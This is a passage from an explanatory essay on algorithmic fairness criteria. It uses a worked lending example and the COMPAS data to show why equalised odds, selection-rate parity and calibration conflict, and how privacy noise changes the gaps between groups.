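3. A group's TPR and FPR measure the chances of its members with each label.
4. Therefore TPR and FPR should be equal across groups.

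Premise 1 is the moral one. *Fair equality of chances*, a theory of what makes imperfect procedures fair, states it in general form: people who are equal in the relevant respect should have the same expectation of the benefit, whatever their group. The premise is appealing, especially if you picture two defendants who would both stay out of trouble, one of whom is twice as likely as the other to be jailed.

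However, premise 1 concerns only how people fare relative to each other. It is satisfied even when everyone's chances are equally bad, so the lender in the worked case could comply by making 25 more bad loans. Someone who cares mainly about how well each person does will want a reason to accept that.

Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds gives companies a reason to improve their data. A company that classifies one group poorly must give up accuracy in all groups, so it loses money until it finds better data on that group. Without the criterion, the company's uncertainty harms people in that group, who can do little about it. This is a decent argument where better data exist and the company can afford them, but otherwise the extra errors are permanent.

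Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that the incentive favours better risk scores. In the Broward County data, they used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, to measure how well the scores ranked defendants. It was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, so worse information about Black defendants did not explain their much higher FPR. They then made the Black defendants' scores less informative by replacing individual risks with averages. The FPR for Black defendants fell as their scores got worse, and it matched the FPR for white defendants when the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

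That is a serious problem for FPR parity alone, but less so for equalised odds. Blurring the scores also reduced the share of actual reoffenders who scored above the threshold, and checking TPR would reveal this drop.

### Labels that nobody observes

Premise 2 fails if the labels are biased, as re-arrest labels may be. Equal measured error rates then guarantee little. Hardt and colleagues accept this and advise choosing a reliable label.

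Labels can also be missing, usually not at random, because outcomes are known only for the people an earlier decision-maker chose to lend to or release. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose the lender tests a new classifier on its past borrowers. It had lent to everyone in group A, and the new classifier accepts 400 of the 500 who repaid, for a TPR of 0.80. In group B it had lent only to people with strong files, including 100 of the 200 who would repay, and the new classifier accepts 95 of those 100, for a measured TPR of 0.95. This difference makes the classifier look biased against group A.

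Whether the classifier really favours group B depends on the 100 good applicants in that group whom the lender turned away. If the classifier would accept 65 of them, the group's true TPR is 160 / 200 = 0.80 and there is no gap. If it would accept only 25, the true TPR is 120 / 200 = 0.60, and the classifier disadvantages the group it appeared to favour. The lender's records are identical in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

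One response is to define the label more carefully. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) discuss counterfactual equalised odds in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. This criterion compares people by what would happen under a particular decision, such as whether they would repay a loan if they got it. It is useful when the decision itself affects the outcome. For example, a student whom one college rejects may graduate from another, so "graduated" is not the same as "would have graduated here".

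Even with a better definition, the lender still lacks outcomes for the applicants it rejected. It can estimate them from similar people it did lend to, but this works only if the two sets of people really are similar. Or it can lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, which gives trustworthy error rates. A bank might accept the resulting losses, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random.

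### One threshold, unequal error rates

Premise 3 has a problem even with perfect labels, because error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the lender treats the group's members. Suppose the lender accurately estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and accepts everyone above 50%. Groups C and D have 1,000 applicants each. In group C, half have an 80% chance of repaying and half have a 20% chance. In group D, the figures are 60% and 40%.

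| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | 300 / 500 = 0.60 |
| FPR | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 200 / 500 = 0.40 |

The lender applies the same standard to everyone and the base rates are equal, yet equalised odds fails because the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates each differ by 0.20. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Lawyers and economists usually judge discrimination at the margin, by whether people face the same threshold, but error rates average over people on both sides of the threshold, including those far from it.

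Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a medical example, based on about 15,000 US adults, of a recommendation to screen anyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have the disease, and the risks are distributed differently in the two groups. A single threshold therefore screens 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes, against 67% of white Americans without it. To equalise these false positive rates, doctors would have to skip some higher-risk Asian patients or test some lower-risk white ones. Since there is no shortage of tests, that would hurt some patients without helping others.

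They also prove that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, no decision rule that maximises total benefit has exactly equal FPRs or exactly equal selection rates. "Almost every" means roughly that you would never hit an exception by picking distributions at random. The theorem rules out only exact parity, so the gap could be large or trivial.

In the Broward County data, about 21% of Black defendants were rearrested for violent offences, compared with 12% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that the best policy is to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk, and calculate that equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (Their text prints these thresholds in reverse, but their discussion of who is harmed only makes sense in this order.) Courts would then jail white defendants they should release,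 and release high-risk Black defendants, whose most likely victims live in Black communities.

Defenders of equalised odds have a good reply to part of this objection. The spread of estimated risks depends on what the lender knows. In the example of groups C and D, the lender may simply have better information about group C. With equally good files on group D, it might find that half of those applicants also had an 80% chance of repaying. In that case, people in group D who would repay are being refused loans because the lender knows too little about them, which is visible in the TPR gap but not in a check that everyone faces the same threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe how a bank could abuse a single threshold by judging applicants only on their postcode and ignoring their income and credit history, so that creditworthy people in poor areas would all fall below it.

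The reply is weaker when base rates differ. Better information can narrow the gaps in error rates, but the gaps generally disappear only when prediction is perfect, and nobody can predict crime or default perfectly. Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether people are owed the same standard given the evidence about them or the same chance given how they would actually behave.

It is impossible to tell from error rates alone why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary cases. In the first, the score uses a proxy for group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home, that has no other bearing on the outcome. In the second, it uses income, which directly determines whether people repay. The first looks like profiling, while the second looks legitimate. Yet the group labels, true labels and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases,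 so no test based only on those three things can tell the cases apart.

Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates, since a plainly fair algorithm can have unequal ones even when base rates are equal. The only statistical criterion he does not reject is calibration, which requires a given risk score to correspond to the same actual risk in every group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, replies that in ordinary settings such as hiring, we don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias either.

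Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* suggests treating all such criteria as evidence of bias instead of as conditions that a fair system must meet. Hedden's position is compatible with this, and Hardt and colleagues said much the same about their own criterion in 2016. Treating it as evidence is probably the most defensible use of equalised odds. An auditor who finds a TPR gap of 0.20 should ask whether the groups faced the same threshold, whether the lender had equally good information about both, and how it obtained the labels. Anyone who wants to force the gap to zero needs to defend premise 1 for the decision at hand, including the extra errors that parity may require.

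## Why the three parities cannot all hold at once

The lender's original classifier has equal TPRs and equal FPRs, but a selection-rate gap of 0.21. Better engineering can't remove that gap while keeping the other two parities, because when base rates differ, all three can hold only if the classifier's predictions carry no information about the true label.

### The gap identity

Write p, T and F for group A's base rate, TPR and FPR, and p′, T′ and F′ for group B's. Each group's selection rate is its base rate times its TPR, plus the remaining share times its FPR, so

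selection gap = [pT − p′T′] + [(1 − p)F − (1 − p′)F′]

Each bracket is a difference between two products. For any four numbers,

xy − x′y′ = (mean of x and x′)(y − y′) + (mean of y and y′)(x − x′)

as you can check by multiplying out. Applied to the left bracket, this gives (mean p)(TPR gap) + (mean TPR)(base-rate gap). The right bracket becomes (1 − mean p)(FPR gap) − (mean FPR)(base-rate gap), with a minus sign because 1 − p falls as p rises. Mean TPR minus mean FPR is mean J, so the sum is

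selection gap = (mean p)(TPR gap) + (1 − mean p)(FPR gap) + (mean J)(base-rate gap)

Each gap is group A's value minus group B's, and each mean is the plain average of the two groups' values. The identity holds exactly for any classifier and any two groups. Privacy noise can change each term in the identity, so it can affect the two kinds of fairness gap differently.

Under equalised odds, the TPR and FPR gaps are zero, so only the last term remains. For the lender, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Selection-rate parity requires that product to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or if J is zero, meaning the classifier does no better than chance.

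In the COMPAS counts that ProPublica published, the selection gap between Black and white defendants is 0.240. The identity splits this gap into a TPR term of 0.090, an FPR term of 0.117 and a base-rate term of 0.034. Only the base-rate term, about a seventh of the gap, would remain if the tool had equal error rates and kept its average J.

### Two out of three

The lender can have any two of the parities if it gives up the third. Suppose it wants equal selection rates of 0.45 and equal TPRs of 0.80. It must then accept 450 people from group B, of whom only 160 would repay. The other 290 come from the 800 who would default, so group B's FPR is 290 / 800 = 0.3625, compared with 0.10 in group A. In the identity, the FPR term is now −0.171 and the base-rate term is +0.171.

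The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues can produce this result. For each applicant in group B, the lender keeps the classifier's prediction with probability 0.625, accepts outright with probability 0.30 and rejects outright with probability 0.075. This lowers group B's J from 0.70 to 0.4375.

Equal selection rates and equal FPRs are harder to combine. If group B's FPR stays at 0.10, the lender can accept at most 200 good and 80 bad applicants from that group, so the common selection rate can't exceed 0.28. If group B also keeps its TPR of 0.80, the common rate is 0.24, and the lender has to turn away most of group A's good applicants.

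| Parities that hold | Selection rate, A / B | TPR, A / B | FPR, A / B | Mistakes among 2,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | 0.45 / 0.24 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 270 |
| Selection and TPR | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.3625 | 480 |
| Selection and FPR | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 480 |

Equalising selection rates adds 210 mistakes, either bad loans to group B or refusals to people in group A who would have repaid.

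### The least error that selection-rate parity allows

A lender that keeps selection-rate parity but gives up both TPR and FPR parity has more choice over which errors it makes, but it still can't avoid errors when the two groups' base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under selection-rate parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

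False positives raise a group's selection rate relative to its base rate, and false negatives lower it. The gap between the two rates is therefore the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, divided by the group's size. The error rate is the sum of those numbers divided by the group's size, so it is at least as large as the gap. Now suppose both groups have the same selection rate s. Group A's base rate is 0.50 and group B's is 0.20, so A's error rate is at least the distance from s to 0.50, and B's is at least the distance from s to 0.20. Those distances add up to at least 0.30 for any s, so the two error rates do too.

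The original classifier's error rates are 0.15 and 0.12, which sum to 0.27. A classifier with equal selection rates must have a sum of at least 0.30, however good its data. A lender with perfect foresight could reach that minimum by accepting 350 people from each group, but it would refuse 150 good applicants in group A and make 150 bad loans in group B.

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 0.15 or more. High overall accuracy can hide this. If group B made up only 5% of applicants, a lender with perfect foresight could accept half of each group, make no mistakes in group A and have an error rate of 0.30 in group B, yet its overall error rate would be 0.015.

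Zhao and Gordon also prove that when parity is only approximate, the error rates sum to at least the base-rate gap minus the selection gap. To keep its total at 0.27, the lender must accept a selection gap of at least 0.03. This is only a necessary condition, so the lender may need a much larger gap.

They tested their theory on the Adult data, where the base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a gap of 0.197. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal features. Training penalised the first network when the second network's predictions were accurate.

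| Weight on the penalty | Selection gap | Sum of the two error rates | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

The results are consistent with the theorem but test it only weakly. The unpenalised network's errors already summed to 0.275, well above the 0.197 that exact parity requires, so the theorem doesn't explain why errors rose. Removing most of the selection gap added 0.02 to the summed error, and removing the last 0.004 of the gap added another 0.065. The bound matters most for accurate classifiers, because inaccurate ones already make more errors than it requires.

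### The conflict on a graph

Bargh and colleagues derive the same condition as the gap identity and then draw it on the graph of TPR against FPR. Choosing a selection rate q confines each group to a straight line:

TPR = q/p − FPR × (1 − p)/p

The slope depends only on the base rate and is −1 for group A and −4 for group B. Lines with different slopes cross only once, and these always cross where FPR and TPR both equal q. At q = 0.45, group A's line is TPR = 0.9 − FPR and group B's is TPR = 2.25 − 4 × FPR, so they meet at (0.45, 0.45). That point is on the diagonal, where J is zero and the classifier is no better than a lottery. To do better, the lender has to put the groups at different points.

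On group B's line, where the selection rate is 0.45, the FPR is lowest when the lender accepts every good applicant in the group. That minimum is 0.3125, so group B's FPR must be at least three times the 0.10 in group A.

Bargh and colleagues also consider a classifier that separates good applicants from bad equally well in both groups, so they share one ROC curve. Equal selection rates still put the groups at different points on the curve, and the group with the lower base rate has both the higher TPR and the higher FPR. In effect, the lender applies a lower threshold to that group. People may see this as favouritism if they trust the recorded base rates, or as a correction if they don't.

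Their advice is mostly for agencies that lack true labels. The Dutch human rights institute's framework for risk profiling recommends the equivalent of selection-rate parity without mentioning error rates. They want agencies to look for unequal base rates before relying on selection-rate parity, because selection rates can be equal when error rates are not, or vice versa. They add that checking during training and testing that a model ignores group membership isn't enough, because the parities still conflict if base rates differ between groups in the population to which the agency later applies the model.

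This advice is hard to follow because base rates depend on true labels, which these agencies lack. In the Dutch grant case, the agency could estimate the share of ineligible students in each group by investigating a random sample, and even a rough estimate would be useful. Since J can't exceed 1, the selection gap under equalised odds can't be larger than the base-rate gap. Suppose the agency investigates 30% of one group and 10% of another. If the groups' ineligibility rates can't plausibly differ by 20 percentage points, their error rates must be unequal. In Broward County the selection gap was 0.24 and the base-rate gap was 0.12, so this check would have revealed unequal error rates without anyone calculating them.

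Bargh and colleagues conclude that when base rates differ, only random selection can satisfy both criteria. That is unworkable for a lender, but an agency choosing whose grant to check might reasonably accept it. Random checks find fewer ineligible students for the same effort, though they also produce the labels the agency was missing.

### The COMPAS dispute

The "impossibility theorem" of fairness usually refers to a different result, which came out of the argument over COMPAS. ProPublica called the tool biased because its FPR was much higher for Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on predictive parity, meaning that the share of people marked positive who are truly positive is the same in each group. That share, the positive predictive value (PPV), was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones,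 so a judge could read a score above "low" in much the same way for either. ProPublica answered that the tool looks very different to defendants it wrongly classes as future criminals.

Both sides had their numbers roughly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four cells tie the measures together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their FPRs are proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds of a positive label. These odds were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so with equal PPVs and TPRs, the FPR for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the FPR for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91 because Black defendants also had a higher TPR, which their slightly higher PPV only partly offset. Chouldechova describes the unequal error rates as a direct consequence of predictive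 parity and unequal base rates. Those two conditions explain why the error rates differ, but not the full size of the difference. The error rates still differed substantially when the cut-off was moved so that only scores above 7 counted as high risk.

She also calculates how the imbalance affects punishment. If a high-risk score adds 12 months to a penalty, the FPR difference of 0.21 means that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants serve 2.6 months more on average.

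*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing error that inflated the overall base rate of reoffending in ProPublica's file from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affects predictive values, but it hardly changes FPR or TPR, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. Calibration requires scores to match actual rates in each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are actually positive. Balance requires the average score among people who are actually positive to be the same in both groups, and likewise for people who are actually negative. Calibration and balance can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

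Replacing selection rates with average scores in the gap identity gives a short proof. J then becomes the average score of actual positives minus that of actual negatives. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the gap in average scores equals the base-rate gap. Balance makes the gap in average scores equal to J times the base-rate gap. If base rates differ, calibration and balance can both hold only if J is 1. The proof needs only the gap in average scores to equal the base-rate gap, a weaker condition than calibration that philosophers call base-rate tracking. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves this more general version and shows that it also holds when groups are compared by ratios instead of differences.

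When base rates differ, the exceptions to these conflicts are therefore not the same:

| Criterion combined with equalised odds | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | J = 0, a lottery |
| Calibration or base-rate tracking | J = 1, perfect prediction |
| Predictive parity | FPR = 0, no false positives (or, absurdly, TPR = 0) |

The lender's original classifier has equal error rates but a PPV of 0.89 in group A and 0.67 in group B, so it fails predictive parity too. Improving the classifier while keeping equalised odds would reduce the conflict with predictive parity but worsen the conflict with selection-rate parity. At J = 0.7, the selection gap is 0.21, which is 0.09 less than the base-rate gap. As J approaches 1, the selection gap grows to the full base-rate gap of 0.30.

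In the papers behind the better-known theorem, selection-rate parity is explicitly a separate matter. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish it from their balance conditions, and Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to motivate for predicting reoffending. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, comes closer to selection-rate parity with a third criterion, which compares the number of positive predictions with the number of actual positives. In the COMPAS data, this ratio is 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white ones. However, two groups can have equal ratios and different selection rates. If 50% of one group and 20% of the other would repay a loan, a lender that predicts repayment perfectly accepts exactly those shares, and its ratio is 1 in both groups.

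### Does approximate parity help?

These conflicts are all between exact equalities, but a practical audit usually tolerates small differences. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a little tolerance makes the better-known conflict much less serious. They let FPR, the false-negative rate (FNR, or 1 − TPR) and accuracy each differ between groups by up to γ, and calculated what share of all combinations of FPR and FNR remains possible. With a base-rate gap of d, the share is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². At γ = 0.05 and d = 0.3, it is 56%.

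They then replaced accuracy with PPV and tested 32 combinations of task and sensitive attribute from five real datasets. In 29 of them, they found a set of people that a decision-maker could select while keeping all three measures close and losing no PPV. In the Bangladeshi diabetes data, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, this worked only if the decision-maker selected 5% to 10% of patients. The search used the true labels, so it showed that suitable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open the problem of finding them from the features with a model.

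Their optimism carries over only partly to selection-rate parity. Suppose the selection, TPR and FPR gaps may each be as large as γ. The weights on the TPR and FPR gaps in the identity add up to 1, so together those terms can offset at most γ of the base-rate term. The selection gap can absorb another γ. Hence

mean J ≤ 2γ / base-rate gap

With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender's mean J can be at most 1/3. To keep its J of 0.7, the lender would need a tolerance of 0.105, and its TPR and FPR would both have to be 0.105 higher in group B than in group A.

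This condition also permits 56% of the combinations, but a worse set of them. The permitted region is a band around the diagonal where TPR equals FPR, which is where the lotteries lie. When accuracy is the third measure, the band instead surrounds the line where FPR equals FNR and includes the perfect classifier.

How much this matters depends on the base rates and on how good the classifier is:

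| Data | Base-rate gap | Highest mean J with every gap within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Adult, by sex | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| The lender | 0.30 | 0.33 |

When the base-rate gap is 0.10 or less, a tolerance of 0.05 removes the conflict. COMPAS has a mean J of only 0.28, so the identity would allow all three gaps to be below 0.02. Its actual gaps of 0.20 to 0.24 were not mathematically necessary, at least for these three criteria. The conflict is serious for a good classifier applied to groups with very different base rates.

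A tolerance in percentage points can also be too loose when few people are selected. Suppose the lender can fund only 5% of its applicants, makes no false positives and accepts one in seven of the good applicants in each group. It accepts about 71 people from group A and 29 from group B. The selection gap is 0.043, which is within the tolerance, but the ratio of selection rates is 0.40, half the 0.80 that the four-fifths rule requires. With no false positives and equal TPRs, that ratio always equals the ratio of the base rates, however few people the lender accepts.

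## How noise changes each gap

Noise makes a classifier's predictions less informative, which lowers J. By the gap identity, this reduces the conflict between selection-rate parity and equalised odds. But noise can also create gaps in TPR and FPR, which can add to the selection gap or offset it. The outcome depends on whether the noise damages both groups' predictions equally, and on what the classifier predicts instead.

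### A model of a degraded classifier

Suppose the lender follows each of its original classifier's predictions with probability 1 − r. Otherwise it ignores the prediction and accepts the applicant with probability q. A group's TPR becomes

new TPR = (1 − r) × old TPR + r × q

and the same formula gives its new FPR and selection rate. Every rate moves a fraction r of the way from its old value towards q. TPR and FPR both gain the same r × q, so it cancels out of J, which falls to (1 − r) times its old value.

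This is a simplified model of a degraded classifier, not a differentially private mechanism, because nothing in it ties r to a privacy budget. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) briefly mention the closest private method in *How unfair is private learning?*, which is to apply randomised response to an accurate classifier's answers. With r = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the lender reports the classifier's answer 95% of the time and the opposite 5% of the time, so one answer has an ε of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If the ε values are simply added, 2,000 answers would have an ε of about 5,900, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. With q = 0, even a single answer has no finite ε, because the lender accepts an applicant only if the classifier did.

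Real mechanisms also damage some predictions more than others within a group. In PATE, many "teacher" models trained on separate private records vote on how to label public data. The system adds random noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) derives how often the noise changes the winner. With 150 teachers and noise of standard deviation 50, it overturns a unanimous vote on a yes-or-no label 1.7% of the time, but by the same reasoning it overturns a vote of 80 to 70 about 44% of the time. A single r for a whole group therefore averages over clear and borderline cases, and a group with more borderline cases will tend to have a higher r.

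Differential privacy may do little harm to fairness when there is plenty of training data. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) proves a limit on how much privacy can change common fairness measures, under some conditions on the model. The limit roughly halves when the number of training records doubles, and it is lower for models that classify each group confidently.

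### Equal noise

If r and q are the same for both groups, r × q cancels when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. The selection, TPR and FPR gaps all shrink to 1 − r times their original size, and so does J.

With r = 0.25 and q = 0.5, the lender's selection rates become 0.4625 and 0.305, so the gap falls from 0.21 to 0.1575, while the error-rate gaps stay at zero. J falls from 0.70 to 0.525, and the selection gap is still J times the base-rate gap. The criteria conflict less only because the predictions carry less information. The lender now makes about 450 mistakes among its 2,000 applicants, up from 270.

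The ratio of selection rates can also improve, but only if q is above zero. To reach the four-fifths threshold with q = 0.5, the lender would have to replace 55% of its predictions with coin tosses, and it would make about 670 mistakes. If it instead rejected everyone whose prediction was replaced (q = 0), both selection rates would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay at 0.53 for any r below 1.

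Random noise narrows gaps easily, so it is a useful benchmark for methods designed to narrow them. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) uses it this way for image models that may decline to answer when their confidence is low. The gap in this case is the difference between groups in how often the model answers. The paper mixes a standard confidence score with random numbers in varying proportions. It calls another score "noise-dominated" if one of these mixtures does at least as well on both the gap and the error rate, and better on at least one. An auditor could apply the same test to a lender's fairness method.

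### Unequal noise

Now let r be 0.1 for group A and 0.4 for group B, with q = 0.5 for both. The replacement predictions add 0.05 to each of group A's rates and 0.20 to each of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.77 | 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.20 = 0.68 | 0.09 |
| FPR | 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.14 | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Selection rate | 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.455 | 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.344 | 0.111 |
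| J | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The selection gap has almost halved, from 0.21 to 0.111, but equalised odds no longer holds. In group B, 24 fewer good applicants get loans, and the lender makes 128 more bad loans. An auditor who saw only the selection rates would report an improvement.

The gap identity shows where the change came from. The mean base rate is 0.35 and the mean J is now 0.525, so

selection gap = 0.35 × 0.09 + 0.65 × (−0.12) + 0.525 × 0.30 = 0.0315 − 0.078 + 0.1575 = 0.111

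The base-rate term fell from 0.21 to 0.1575 because J fell. The rest of the reduction comes from group B's higher FPR, which means extra bad loans are making the selection rates look more equal.

With q = 0, the lender rejects everyone whose prediction it loses. Group A's TPR is then 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 and group B's is 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48, a gap of 0.24. The FPRs are 0.09 and 0.06, and the selection rates are 0.405 and 0.144. In the identity,

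selection gap = 0.35 × 0.24 + 0.65 × 0.03 + 0.525 × 0.30 = 0.084 + 0.0195 + 0.1575 = 0.261

J is the same as it was with q = 0.5, but the selection gap has grown instead of shrinking. Fewer than half of group B's good applicants now get loans.

### The role of the fallback prediction

The classifier's fallback, q, is the prediction people get when the noise has destroyed the information about them. The table varies only q and keeps r at 0.1 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

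| Fallback | Selection gap | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject (q = 0) | 0.261 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Coin toss (q = 0.5) | 0.111 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Accept (q = 1) | −0.039 | −0.06 | −0.27 |
| Each group's old selection rate | 0.21 | 0.189 | −0.021 |

In the last row, the lender replaces lost predictions with random ones at each group's usual acceptance rate. Good applicants in group B become much less likely to get a loan than those in group A, but an audit of selection rates alone would not detect this.

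No common value of q can rescue equalised odds here. When a classifier starts with equal error rates, the new gaps are

TPR gap = (old TPR − q) × (r for B − r for A)

FPR gap = (old FPR − q) × (r for B − r for A)

The TPR and FPR gaps are both zero only if q equals both the old TPR and the old FPR, which would mean that J was already zero. For the lender, the TPR gap always exceeds the FPR gap by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The best compromise is q = 0.45, where the TPR gap is 0.105 and the FPR gap is −0.105.

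The gaps also depend on which group the noise affects more. If r is 0.4 for group A and 0.1 for group B, with rejection as the fallback, the selection gap falls to 0.054. The TPR gap is again 0.24 in size, but now good applicants in group A are less likely to be selected than those in group B.

A coin toss is the natural fallback for randomised response, but a trained model that has learned little is more likely to predict whichever label is more common, which for group B means rejection. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024) provides some evidence of a fallback like this in language models that flag abusive comments. Under stricter privacy, the models flagged fewer comments. Equalised odds improved, but the measure of selection-rate parity moved in opposite directions on the two datasets. Equal noise would not cause this, so if the replacement model applies,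 r or q must have differed between groups in at least one dataset.

The formulas also explain why a gap can grow and then disappear as privacy gets stricter. The TPR gap depends on the difference between the two values of r, which is zero both when neither group has lost anything and when both have lost everything. Sanyal and colleagues observed this pattern in the difference between a minority's error rate and the overall one. At very small ε, a classifier trained on synthetic data was only about 60% accurate and the difference was small. Among classifiers with at least 80% accuracy, the difference grew as privacy got stricter.

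### The cost of repairing unequal damage

Unequal noise is especially harmful to a lender that must satisfy equalised odds. In *Beyond Blackwell*, van Rooyen (2026) compares two noisy signals of whether someone will repay, for two groups of equal size, each with a base rate of 0.5. Suppose the first signal is wrong for 10% of people in each group, while the second is always right for one group and wrong for 20% of the other. A lender that simply follows either signal makes the wrong decision for 10% of applicants.

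Under equalised odds, the lender can still follow the first signal, but the second becomes useless. Suppose the lender accepts people with probability a if the second signal is positive and b if it is negative. Among those who would default, it accepts a share b of the first group and 0.8b + 0.2a of the other. These shares are equal only if a = b, so the lender has to ignore the signal and is wrong half the time.

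The result is this extreme because the lender in the example can't use the applicant's group. If it could, it would do better to misclassify 20% of the first group on purpose, as in Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, for an overall error rate of 20%. In the lending example with coin tosses, the equivalent repair is to raise r for group A to 0.4 as well. The error-rate gaps then close, the selection gap is 0.126, and J is 0.42 in both groups.

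*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) equalises a chosen error measure by withholding predictions from randomly chosen people, but acknowledges that most practitioners would object to this randomisation, especially in health care or criminal justice.

### Noise in the features

A mechanism that adds the same noise to everyone's data may still damage one group's predictions more. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved a version of this for linear regression, even with unlimited data. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and their applicants' true financial strength averages 60 and 40 respectively. The variance is 100 within each group and therefore 200 overall. A lender sees each figure plus random noise with variance 50. Noise makes up a fifth of the total variance, so the best linear prediction moves every figure a fifth of the way towards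 the overall average of 50. Group A's average prediction is therefore 58, which is 2 points too low, and group B's is 42, which is 2 points too high.

Telling the model each person's group removes these average errors, but two applicants with identical true finances then receive predictions that differ by 6.7 points on average, purely because of their group. In three real datasets, Khani and Liang found that added noise widened differences mainly where the groups' features had different averages or spreads. It had little effect on the difference between men and women at law school, whose features had similar averages and spreads.

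Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, study noisy features in classification. They ask how well the best possible classifier could still separate positives from negatives within each group. Write P₀ for the distribution of a group's features among negatives and P₁ for the distribution among positives. Their measure of separability, called Chernoff information, is

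C = −log of the smallest value, for u between 0 and 1, of ∫ P₀(x)^(1−u) × P₁(x)^u dx

C is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The best classifier's error rate is at most e^(−C). *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) had earlier used Chernoff information to show that when C differs between groups, enforcing equal opportunity reduces accuracy. Nichani and colleagues track how this difference changes as they add noise.

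The formula is simple for a single feature that has a normal distribution with the same variance v among positives and negatives. If their averages are a distance d apart, C = d²/(8v). Gaussian noise with variance n leaves d unchanged and raises v to v + n, so the difference between the groups is

| d_A² / (8(v_A + n)) − d_B² / (8(v_B + n)) |

This difference can grow or shrink when n rises from 0 to 1, as two of their examples show. The error rates in the table are the lowest possible for those parameters with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

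| Example | Group | d | v | C, before → after | Lowest error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening | A | 16.5 | 5.90 | 5.76 → 4.93 | 0.03% → 0.08% |
| Widening | B | 3.3 | 0.30 | 4.50 → 1.05 | 0.13% → 7.4% |
| Narrowing | A | 5.5 | 9.00 | 0.42 → 0.38 | 18.0% → 19.2% |
| Narrowing | B | 2.4 | 0.06 | 11.52 → 0.68 | almost 0 → 12.2% |

The difference in C rises from 1.26 to 3.88 in the widening example and falls from 11.1 to 0.30 in the narrowing example. The noise harms group B more in both examples because group B's positives and negatives are close together with little spread, and noise of variance 1 is much larger than that spread. The difference therefore grows if group B was already the harder group to classify and shrinks if it was the easier one.

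Chernoff information is on a logarithmic scale, so these figures can mislead. In the narrowing example, the difference in C falls by a factor of 37, but the gap in error rates falls only from 18 percentage points to 7, and group A's error rate rises slightly. At a noise variance of about 2, the difference in C reaches zero, and the best classifier misclassifies about 20% of each group.

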